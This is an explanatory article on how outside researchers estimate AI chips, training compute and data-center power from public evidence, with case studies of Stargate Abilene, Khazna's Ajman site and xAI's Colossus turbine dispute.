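# Counting AI Compute from Outside: How Public Evidence Is Used to Check AI Hardware, Training Runs and Deployments

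## What outsiders count and why

AI compute is the calculating capacity of chips specialized for artificial intelligence, or the calculations done on those chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, and owners seldom say how many they run or what they use them for. Researchers outside these companies therefore estimate the numbers from satellite images, building permits, company accounts, customs records and court papers. Such an estimate is an open-source tally, meaning one drawn from public sources.

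The usual argument for counting chips, rather than the other ingredients of AI, comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. A few firms control key steps of their manufacture, and a large AI project needs thousands of them in a data center that draws a great deal of power. The paper lists four ways to make AI development more visible. The first is to use public information about a developer's compute to estimate what the developer can do. The other three (compulsory reports, an international chip registry and monitoring of workloads) depend on new rules or on somebody's cooperation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also concede that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and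 some narrow but dangerous systems need few chips.

### Hardware, training runs and deployment

"Compute" can refer to three quantities. Hardware is a stock, the number of chips that exist, or are in a certain building, on a certain date. A training run is an event, the continuous computation that produces a model's weights (the numbers the model consists of). Deployment is the continuing use of a model, for customers or inside the company that made it. Most of it is inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers or actions.

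A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. Analysts measure a chip in FLOP per second and a training run in total FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At its rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need about 8,000 years to do that many operations.

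A company's stock of chips limits how much training and deployment is possible, but it gives little evidence of which took place. A company may train on 100,000 chips in March and serve customers with the same chips in April, and the buildings will look alike from above. The owner of the chips is also not always the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents chips from Amazon, so those chips belong in tallies of both what Amazon owns and what Anthropic uses, and adding the two tallies would count them twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also separates compute used from compute owned.

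### From fans to a model

Outsiders can't see a training run, so analysts infer it from evidence such as cooling equipment on a roof, a permit for diesel generators or a line in a quarterly report. Epoch AI publishes the formulas for most of the steps. The example below applies them to an imaginary campus.

1. **Equipment to power.** From the number and size of the cooling units the analyst works out how much heat they can carry off, and from that the IT power, which is the peak electricity drawn by the computers alone. Say it is 100 megawatts (MW).
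2. **IT power to facility power.** Cooling and other overhead need electricity too. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, so at a PUE of 1.4 the campus needs 140 MW. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. This step lets the analyst compare the estimate with documents that give only the total.
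3. **Power to chips.** Suppose each chip draws 1,000 watts, and the servers and other computing equipment around it raise that by a factor of 1.74. Then 100 MW can supply about 57,000 chips.
4. **Chips to a common unit.** An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's rated 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. If the chips on the imaginary campus are equally fast, it holds about 132,000 H100e.
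5. **Speed to operations.** Chips never reach their rated speed in real work. Utilization is the share they do achieve: an H100 that performs 800 trillion useful operations a second has a utilization of about 40%. At that rate the campus would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.
6. **Operations to a model.** The analyst still has to show who rented the campus in those 90 days, and that the tenant was training one model there.

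Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips from sales revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold four million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200) outside China for $100 billion. That works out at $25,000 each, and at that price another $10 billion of sales would mean 400,000 more chips. This method gives totals for a whole company or the whole world but doesn't show where the chips are. The totals also run ahead of the number of chips in use, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which may be some time before anyone switches them on.

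### How the errors add up

Each step has its own source of error. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. In most cases it does not know which chips a site contains, so it infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. The last two steps are the least certain, because utilization and running time are often guesses and the contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

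Some errors are misreadings, and these tend to be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote double the speed a chip reaches in most real uses, because the quoted figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. A "GB200" is a unit containing two B200 chips. Huang once announced six million Blackwell-generation chips, but he was counting each chip's two pieces of silicon separately, and the usual count would be three million.

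Suppose three steps in an estimate each have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.8. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 2.7. Estimators calculate the combined uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, drawing every uncertain input at random thousands of times and measuring how widely the results vary.

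*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how many A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, were sold in early 2022. It uses sales of roughly $1.77 billion and a price between $10,000 and $15,000. If the simulation draws a price of $11,000, the result is 161,000 chips, while a price of $14,000 gives 127,000. The full simulation also varies the other inputs. Cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results leaves the 90% interval, the range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true number. That interval runs from about 113,000 to 191,000 chips, with a middle value of 148,000.

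Such an interval is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how fast Google moved from one generation of its TPU chips to the next, and about the profit margin on them, which raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%. That is a large change, but it is within the factor of about 1.5 either way that is typical of Epoch AI's intervals. Huang's disclosures allow a rarer test, against the company's own figures. The sales model came quite close for an estimate built from revenue and press reports of prices. It gave 4.3 million Hopper chips where Huang had said four million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips where he had said three million.

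### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100e is popular because every data sheet lists operations per second and 8-bit numbers are now common in both training and inference. Epoch AI itself calls it an "imperfect proxy". The measure leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software.

Memory is the most serious omission. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory both the model's weights and their stored notes on the conversation so far. The arithmetic units often stand idle while the data arrive. The think tank IFP describes the H200 as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. The two count the same in H100e, even though the H200 is better for inference.

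The H20 is harder to represent in H100e. Nvidia made it for China by cutting down a Hopper chip to meet American export limits, which restricted arithmetic speed. Its rated 8-bit speed is 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. Yet it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and reads from it at 4 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35. A tally would count a million H20s as 150,000 H100e, which is about right for estimating training capacity but much too low for estimating how many users the chips can serve.

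The choice of unit can also change a trend. In November 2026 Epoch AI released an index of inference performance, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times in a year, nearly twice as much as 8-bit compute. A Russian-language news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), puts the growth in 8-bit compute at 2.6 times and dates the year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The index assumes one kind of work, in which a model acts as an agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier material already in memory. For that work, one Nvidia GB300 chip counts as eight H200s. When Epoch AI checked the index against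 a real Chinese model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated output, so the index has sizeable errors of its own.

Software changes faster than the hardware being counted. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia reported that its GB300 system had raised its output on one standard test by a factor of 2.7 in six months with no change of hardware. The system's size in H100 equivalents (H100e) stayed the same.

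### Monitoring and verification

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images, in the same sentence, as a tool for monitoring data centers and as a form of independent verification. But monitoring is gathering data about what is there, and verification also requires a stated claim or promise to judge against that data. The claim must be specific enough that it could be false.

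Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, shows why the difference matters. Amazon said that it would have a million of its Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count for the site reached a million in early January 2026, but that count combines satellite analysis with Amazon's own statements. To the extent that it relies on those statements, it cannot serve as a check on Amazon. You et al. wrote on January 7 that nobody had yet confirmed that all the chips were running.

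Verification also requires a narrower error range than describing growth does. If an agreement limited a country to one million H100e, and an outside estimate had an interval of a factor of 1.5 either way, the estimate would have to exceed 1.5 million before the whole interval lay above the limit. The same margin of error is acceptable for describing growth, because a stock that doubles every year soon changes by more than the error.

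### Who keeps the tallies

Epoch AI is funded by donations and commissioned research and publishes its data for free. It says the Stanford AI Index and the British government cite its work. SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm that sells detailed data on chips and data centers to industry and investors. It also runs a free benchmark of chip performance, which planners at AI labs and cloud companies use to decide what to buy, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, counted nuclear weapons before it began studying data centers. Its researcher Hans Kristensen has counted the weapons for more than 20 years using budget papers, treaty data and satellite images, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Two others contribute mainly to counts of China's AI compute: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington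 think tank funded by foundations, companies and governments, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast with paying subscribers.

These groups use one another's data. SemiAnalysis does not publish its absolute figures for Amazon's chips, so Epoch AI measured the growth from an image of a SemiAnalysis chart and used it in its own estimate. Two tallies may therefore agree because one was an input to the other.

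Public counts of AI compute are recent, and they covered training runs before they covered hardware. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, it included only well-known results whose developers had published enough to permit an estimate. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 systems, mostly from company announcements and existing lists, and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019. The data covered perhaps 10–20% of what existed and depended on what owners chose to announce. That November, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a database based on satellite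 images and permits, beginning with 13 American sites. Epoch AI followed it on January 8, 2026 with a database of chip sales, which gave a first world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By September 2026 the site database had grown to 86 data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and in October the institute added a tally of chip imports based on customs records.

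## Estimating one campus from orbit: Stargate Abilene

By November 2026, Epoch AI's site database held 96 data centers, including Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas. The campus is part of Stargate, the $500 billion construction program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that it has 824 MW of IT power and about 1,019,000 H100e, which ranks it third in the database by power and second by compute. Crusoe and Oracle have published many figures about the campus, so outsiders can follow and check the estimate.

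### Finding and recognizing the site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search usually begins with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Abilene was already in an older list of chip clusters. Epoch AI's researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report, then searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find a data center without such a lead, because the buildings may look too generic. Sites under 100 MW are especially easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

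Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of only ten meters per pixel, but they are frequent and clear enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. To count fans, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Epoch AI had five high-resolution images of Abilene by the end of July 2026.

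The equipment around an AI data center distinguishes it from a warehouse or factory of the same size. Chillers and cooling towers are rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators are plainer boxes without fans, lined up along the walls. The substation, where power from the grid arrives, is usually a grey slab covered with transformers and cables in the United States, but it may be inside a building in China or the United Arab Emirates. A warehouse instead has trucks and loading bays around its edges.

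The chillers at Abilene stand in rows beside the buildings, and each unit has 24 fans. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) confirms that they are air-cooled chillers on a closed water loop. Two substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW, connect the campus to the grid. For backup power, Crusoe chose gas turbines over the more typical diesel generators, and its *Impact Report 2024* gives the gas plant a capacity of 350 MW. The campus is 1.2 GW, so analysts would underestimate its peak power if they inferred it from backup capacity, as they often can at other data centers. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity well below the peak is increasingly common at the largest sites.

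### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that computers draw turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. For an air-cooled chiller, the model predicts cooling capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, have a separate model. Fan diameter and the floor space of the unit also help to predict capacity. Two formulas turn the result into power:

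IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes an overhead because the chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and total facility power. Peak PUE is a ratio of capacities. Companies usually publish an annual average PUE instead, which tends to be lower than the peak because hot days need more cooling. For example, Crusoe designs for an average of 1.2 to 1.3, while Epoch AI's default peak value for this type of builder is 1.4.

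If the analyst already knows the number of chips, a different formula gives the power:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking in its server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this route more than the cooling model but seldom has the chip count. More often it has an estimate of IT power and needs the chips:

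Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

100 MW of IT power can support about 48,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are what people in the industry usually mean when they count "GB200s". Each chip is rated at 1,200 watts, and server overhead and IT overhead together multiply that by 1.74, to about 2,090 watts. Each chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.53 H100e, so 100 MW supports roughly 121,000 H100e.

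All of these are figures for capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of it, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI had six estimates of the total facility power of an Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from the cooling model and the chip model. Epoch AI compared the sources and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent estimate, rather than taking an average. The middle of the range is about 165 MW.

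Crusoe's figures make a value near the low end plausible. Dividing 1.2 GW among eight buildings gives 150 MW each. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 GB200s. At 2,090 watts per chip, a full building would need about 104 MW of IT power, or 146 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4.

A third figure comes from Crusoe, which planned to bring 206 MW of "data center capacity" online in 2025 in the first two buildings, or 103 MW per building. If that were total facility power, each building would have only about 74 MW for computers, enough for 35,000 chips. The figure is consistent with the others only if it means IT power, which is how Epoch AI reads it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that companies are also inconsistent at other Stargate sites about whether they report IT power or total power. The developer of the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW of IT power,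 which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW in total.

Since all three figures come from Crusoe, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements. Later statements by Oracle are a better test. Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers but with Escalating Capex and Guidance Pressure* reports that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200s by Oracle's results for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, compared with Epoch AI's figure at the time of 100,000 for the first two buildings. Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call* reported in June 2026 that 42% of the campus had been delivered. In September, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to the customer, accounting for 618 MW, or 75% of the total. Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips there during the quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong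 and so is capital expenditures*. If those chips took the campus from 42% to 75%, the whole campus holds about 397,000, or just under 50,000 per building. The 618 MW also works out to exactly 103 MW for each of the six buildings.

These checks support the figure of 50,000 chips per building, but Epoch AI took that figure from Crusoe. The satellite images of Abilene are therefore more useful for dating when each building began operating than for estimating the number of chips. On September 26, 2025, Epoch AI could see cars neatly parked beside a finished Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. It dated the opening of Building 2 to December 24 from a completion date in a Texas regulatory filing, and an image from January was consistent with that.

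The estimate has also been wrong about dates. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved the other two to May 23. Even that looks slightly early, because it implies that half the campus was running in June, when Oracle put deliveries at 42%. Epoch AI expects the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the listed compute, on November 1, 2026, but no company has confirmed that date. Epoch AI chose it because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and it assumed that Building 3 had needed seven more months from then. Epoch AI's revised date for Building 3 makes that eight months, which would put the last two buildings in late November.

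Thermal images may narrow such gaps. In August 2026 SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite, flew a thermal camera over a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to check whether a hall that looked finished was running.

### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' combined water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule of thumb equates three gallons per minute with one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The listed flow therefore corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

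This confirms the step from fans to cooling capacity, but the step from cooling capacity to IT power is much less accurate. With Google's default PUE of 1.2, the formulas would convert 210.5 MW of cooling into 175 to 210 MW of IT power, whereas Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW per building. Google may have installed spare towers, or towers large enough for hotter chips later. Unused cooling capacity looks the same from above as capacity in use, so even a perfect fan count can lead to a large overestimate of IT power.

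For other sites, Epoch AI has compared the model's estimates with the best reference value available, such as an IT power figure calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates fell between 77% and 118% of those values. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so errors at a new site are likely to be larger than this range suggests. The 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 comes from a separate analysis. For a site estimated at 100 MW, it means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

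Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how its owner runs it. An earlier version of the methodology, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, named fan speed as the unknown, which a still image cannot show. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice, though its comparison sites were ones with better information available.

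### When the cooling looks like something else

A much larger error came from misidentifying the equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, uses 172 fans, each twenty feet across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. That is slightly wider than the fans on the Omaha towers. Epoch AI ran its cooling-tower model on the site and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air past fins and evaporate no water.

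Evaporating water removes far more heat than moving air does. The Omaha towers have a capacity of about 15 MW per fan. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first Fairwater building, and if all 172 fans serve that building, each handles the heat from only about 2 MW of computers. An analyst who confuses the two types of cooling can therefore misestimate a site's power several-fold, even with a correct fan count.

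Fairwater remained hard to estimate. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected around a gigawatt for each building and 3.3 GW for the site by late 2027, and described these figures as more speculative than its others. By July 2026 Epoch AI estimated the IT power of the first two buildings at about 369 MW each. Even with cooling and other overhead added, that is at most about half the earlier figure for each building, so the two estimates differ by well over a factor of 1.4. The newer estimate draws on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data, and its listed sources no longer include the cooling model.

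Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A search for AI data centers that relied only on spotting chillers would therefore miss some large ones. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, so their power has to be estimated from other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

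### Chips that no image can show

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are difficult to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show chips directly, but defends them as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests that images taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, which would help estimate the number of chips but not identify their type.

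Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for sites with visible cooling of a recognizable type. Estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. Their doubt about estimating chips is harder to answer, because an analyst can convert power into a number of chips only if they know the chip type.

The Omaha campus shows how much an estimate depends on the assumed chips. Epoch AI gives each building the same 79 MW of IT power. It puts the first, which opened in April 2024, at 40,000 H100e, the second, which opened that November, at 48,000, and the third, from June 2026, at 111,000. It projects about 400,000 for a fifth in 2028. Since the power is the same, the tenfold rise comes entirely from the chips that Epoch AI assumes Google will have available. The increase between the second and third buildings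 alone is a factor of 2.3, which is more than the usual error in the power estimate.

Plans for a single building can also change. When Crusoe announced the Abilene project in July 2024, it said each building would be able to run up to 100,000 chips. The later figure was 50,000 GB200s.

Permits and their applications resolve only part of the objection, because they help in estimating power and planned construction but much less in identifying the type of chip inside. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The applications often include more detail. Epoch AI has an air permit application for the first two Abilene buildings that includes blueprints, and other applications give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.

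Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and by May 2026 it was preparing the site for a new nine-building layout to replace the original design. Outside the United States, and in some American counties, permits may not be online.

Data on chip sales and ownership come closer to answering Heim and Pilz. Epoch AI infers which chips a site uses from what its owner was buying a quarter earlier. It assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mixture of two TPU generations for a Google site that opened in early 2026. This method is reasonable when a company is buying mostly one kind of chip, but weaker when it is buying several, because sales figures do not show which building got which. Assigning too many new chips to one site means assigning too few to another, so these errors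 can partly cancel in a company's total, but they remain in the estimate for a single campus.

The sales data are not always independent of the site data either. Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon depend partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centers. Inferring chip types from these figures would be circular, so Epoch AI uses only the parts of the ownership data that have another source. For a company like xAI, that leaves its public statements, which outsiders can compare with what they can see at its sites.

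## Checking builders' claims against images: Ajman and Colossus

Construction announcements are easier to check from outside than chip announcements because they usually give a date and concern things a camera can see, such as foundations, steel and generators. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 satellite imagery study covers two sites where such checks are possible: a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The study's author had also helped annotate the satellite images in Epoch AI's database, so the two organizations' readings of Colossus are not fully independent.

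### Ajman: four statements and eight images

Khazna Data Centers, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the 100 MW Ajman project in October 2024. EtihadWE, the utility that will supply the site, reported in *Khazna announces the UAE's first AI-optimised data center* (2024) that Khazna had already broken ground, would finish in 15 months and would have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported an update from Khazna on April 22, 2025. According to the version of the update in TradeArabia's *Khazna breaks ground on two data centre facilities in Abu Dhabi*, the steel structures were "now complete" and the "initial project phase" was due for completion in December 2026.

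The Federation of American Scientists set these statements beside eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025, all of them free.

| Khazna's statement | What the images show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: ground already broken | October 14, 2024: outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth | True |
| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: bare foundation at the eastern end of the main building | False |
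| April 2025: steel structures complete | April 3, 2025: foundations unfinished; August 22, 2025: metal supports close to complete | False, on the usual meaning of the words |
| April 2025: initial phase complete in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: roof well advanced | Plausible, still open |

The later images are the main evidence against Khazna's claim about the steel. The April 3 image was taken 18 days before the statement, so it cannot strictly disprove the claim, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks Khazna could not have finished the steel in that time. In late May and June, the builders were still covering the dark base layer with what was probably concrete. The metal supports were only nearing completion on August 22, four months after Khazna had called them complete.

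All this assumes that "steel structures" means the building's frame, but the Federation of American Scientists concedes that Khazna may have meant something else. The phrase is in the same sentence as "initial project phase", so it could refer to the steel for that phase alone, and Khazna defined neither term. An analyst can check whether a frame stands over the whole foundation, but a vaguer claim lets the company explain afterwards what it meant. The study also suggests that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further ahead than it was. Images can't settle which, because they don't show what Khazna believed about the building's progress.

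The claim about the opening date failed more clearly. On October 27, 2025, after the third quarter had ended, Barakat (2025), writing for S&P Global, still described the site as "set to become operational by 2026". The original promise was doubtful even without images. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, so the two dates in the announcement are consistent only if Khazna was counting from mid-2024 or meant to open some halls before the rest. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, and the December 2026 date is 26 months after the announcement.

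Certification announcements are also easy to misread. Zawya's *Khazna gets key certification for region's first AI liquid cooling data centre* (2026) reports that the Uptime Institute, which sets reliability standards for data centers, had certified the design documents for Ajman. A separate certificate covers constructed facilities, and 22 of Khazna's 30 data centers have it.

Ajman's delay also affects Epoch AI's forecast for a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, 2026, still lists Ajman as due in December. In November 2025, the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi looked three to six months behind Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both sites to be running in December 2026. Its latest high-resolution image of the Abu Dhabi campus is a year old, so the forecast of 200 MW and 253,000 H100e depends partly on Khazna's revised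 date for Ajman. Khazna's first date was wrong by more than a year.

Delays like this are common. A 2026 analysis by the Financial Times and SynMax found about 40% of US projects behind schedule. That percentage depends on which schedule the analyst uses. Ajman is more than a year late by its October 2024 schedule, but as of November 2026 it was still on time by its April 2025 schedule. People face the same choice when they use construction dates as evidence of who moved first in a race.

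### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Colossus is the data center where xAI trains its Grok models. After the project became public in June 2024, xAI began installing gas turbines there because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity. On March 31, 2025, a photographer flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the turbines and later represented opponents of xAI in court. The photographs showed 35 turbines. The law center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number...* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW, nearly three times the 150 MW xAI was receiving from the local utility that spring.

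Nobody seriously disputes the count, but it is harder to establish what it means legally. Local records don't support the Federation of American Scientists' account, which is that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that 35 turbines were therefore a clear violation. According to the timeline in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the group asked the Shelby County Health Department in August 2024 for any permits for the site, and the department found none. That month The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that the turbines had no air permit. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock, which the county approved on July 2.

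On the day of the flight, 35 turbines stood on the site. xAI had applied for permits for 15, and the county had granted none. The application did not set a limit, and the dispute was over whether xAI needed a permit at all.

Local officials said it did not, because an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days (Fortune, 2025). Willison (2025) quotes a webinar speaker named Lynn making a similar argument about all 35 turbines. In a letter, a Memphis coalition (2024) of community and environmental groups had already traced the idea to a federal rule on "nonroad engines". The Clean Air Act requires permits for stationary sources of pollution, such as power plants, but its definition of those sources excludes certain engines that move around. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied in June 2025 that the exemption did not cover turbines, and that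 more than 364 days had passed in any case.

His second point was not yet true when the photographer flew over. Less than ten months had passed since the project was announced, so if the exemption did apply to turbines, it could have covered all 35. Counting the turbines, however accurately, therefore could not have shown whether they were legal.

### What happened to the turbines

The photographs still had an effect. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center notified xAI that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Around then, according to the NAACP, new satellite images showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones. According to the law center's timeline, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the notice. The July permit covered 15 turbines, and the Tri-State Defender reported that they would have equipment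 to cut nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 19, 2025, and concluded that xAI was complying with its permit. That conclusion is fair for the number of turbines, since the permit allows 15. It does not extend to pollution, because an ordinary image cannot show how much nitrogen oxide the turbines emit.

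Opponents appealed against the permit and the county's treatment of the earlier turbines. The county air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one in December 2025, according to the Memphis Flyer. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) reports that the board dismissed it as moot, meaning that a decision would no longer have any practical effect. The board therefore did not rule on whether the 35 turbines had been legal. A month later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weakened the county's position by writing, in a passage quoted by the NAACP, that it had historically regulated combustion turbines as stationary sources, even portable ones.

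By then the dispute had moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had built a gas plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center. In a complaint filed in April, the NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. State regulators had accepted that the turbines were mobile and temporary because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 turbines at the plant.

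The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, saying that it alone could end such suits. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On October 30 she also denied xAI's request to dismiss it. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she found the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. The case can proceed, but the judge has not found that xAI broke the law, and in early November she had not yet ruled on a request to shut the turbines down. Her reading of Mississippi's plan also doesn't settle what Tennessee's rules required in Memphis.

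### Inferring the size of a substation

Analysts can also infer a number from an image instead of checking a company's statement, as they did for the grid connection at Colossus. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marking two substations, one that supplied 8 MW and one, still to be built, that would supply 150 MW. The image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it too could supply about 150 MW.

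The utility's figures agree. The utility said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW, had asked for another 150 MW, and would probably get it that fall from a substation then under construction. But it published its figure five months before the satellite took the image, so the analyst could have known the answer in advance. The method also needs a nearby substation of known capacity for comparison, and the reference used here was slightly off, since the substation planned for 150 MW was supplying 142 MW in May 2025.

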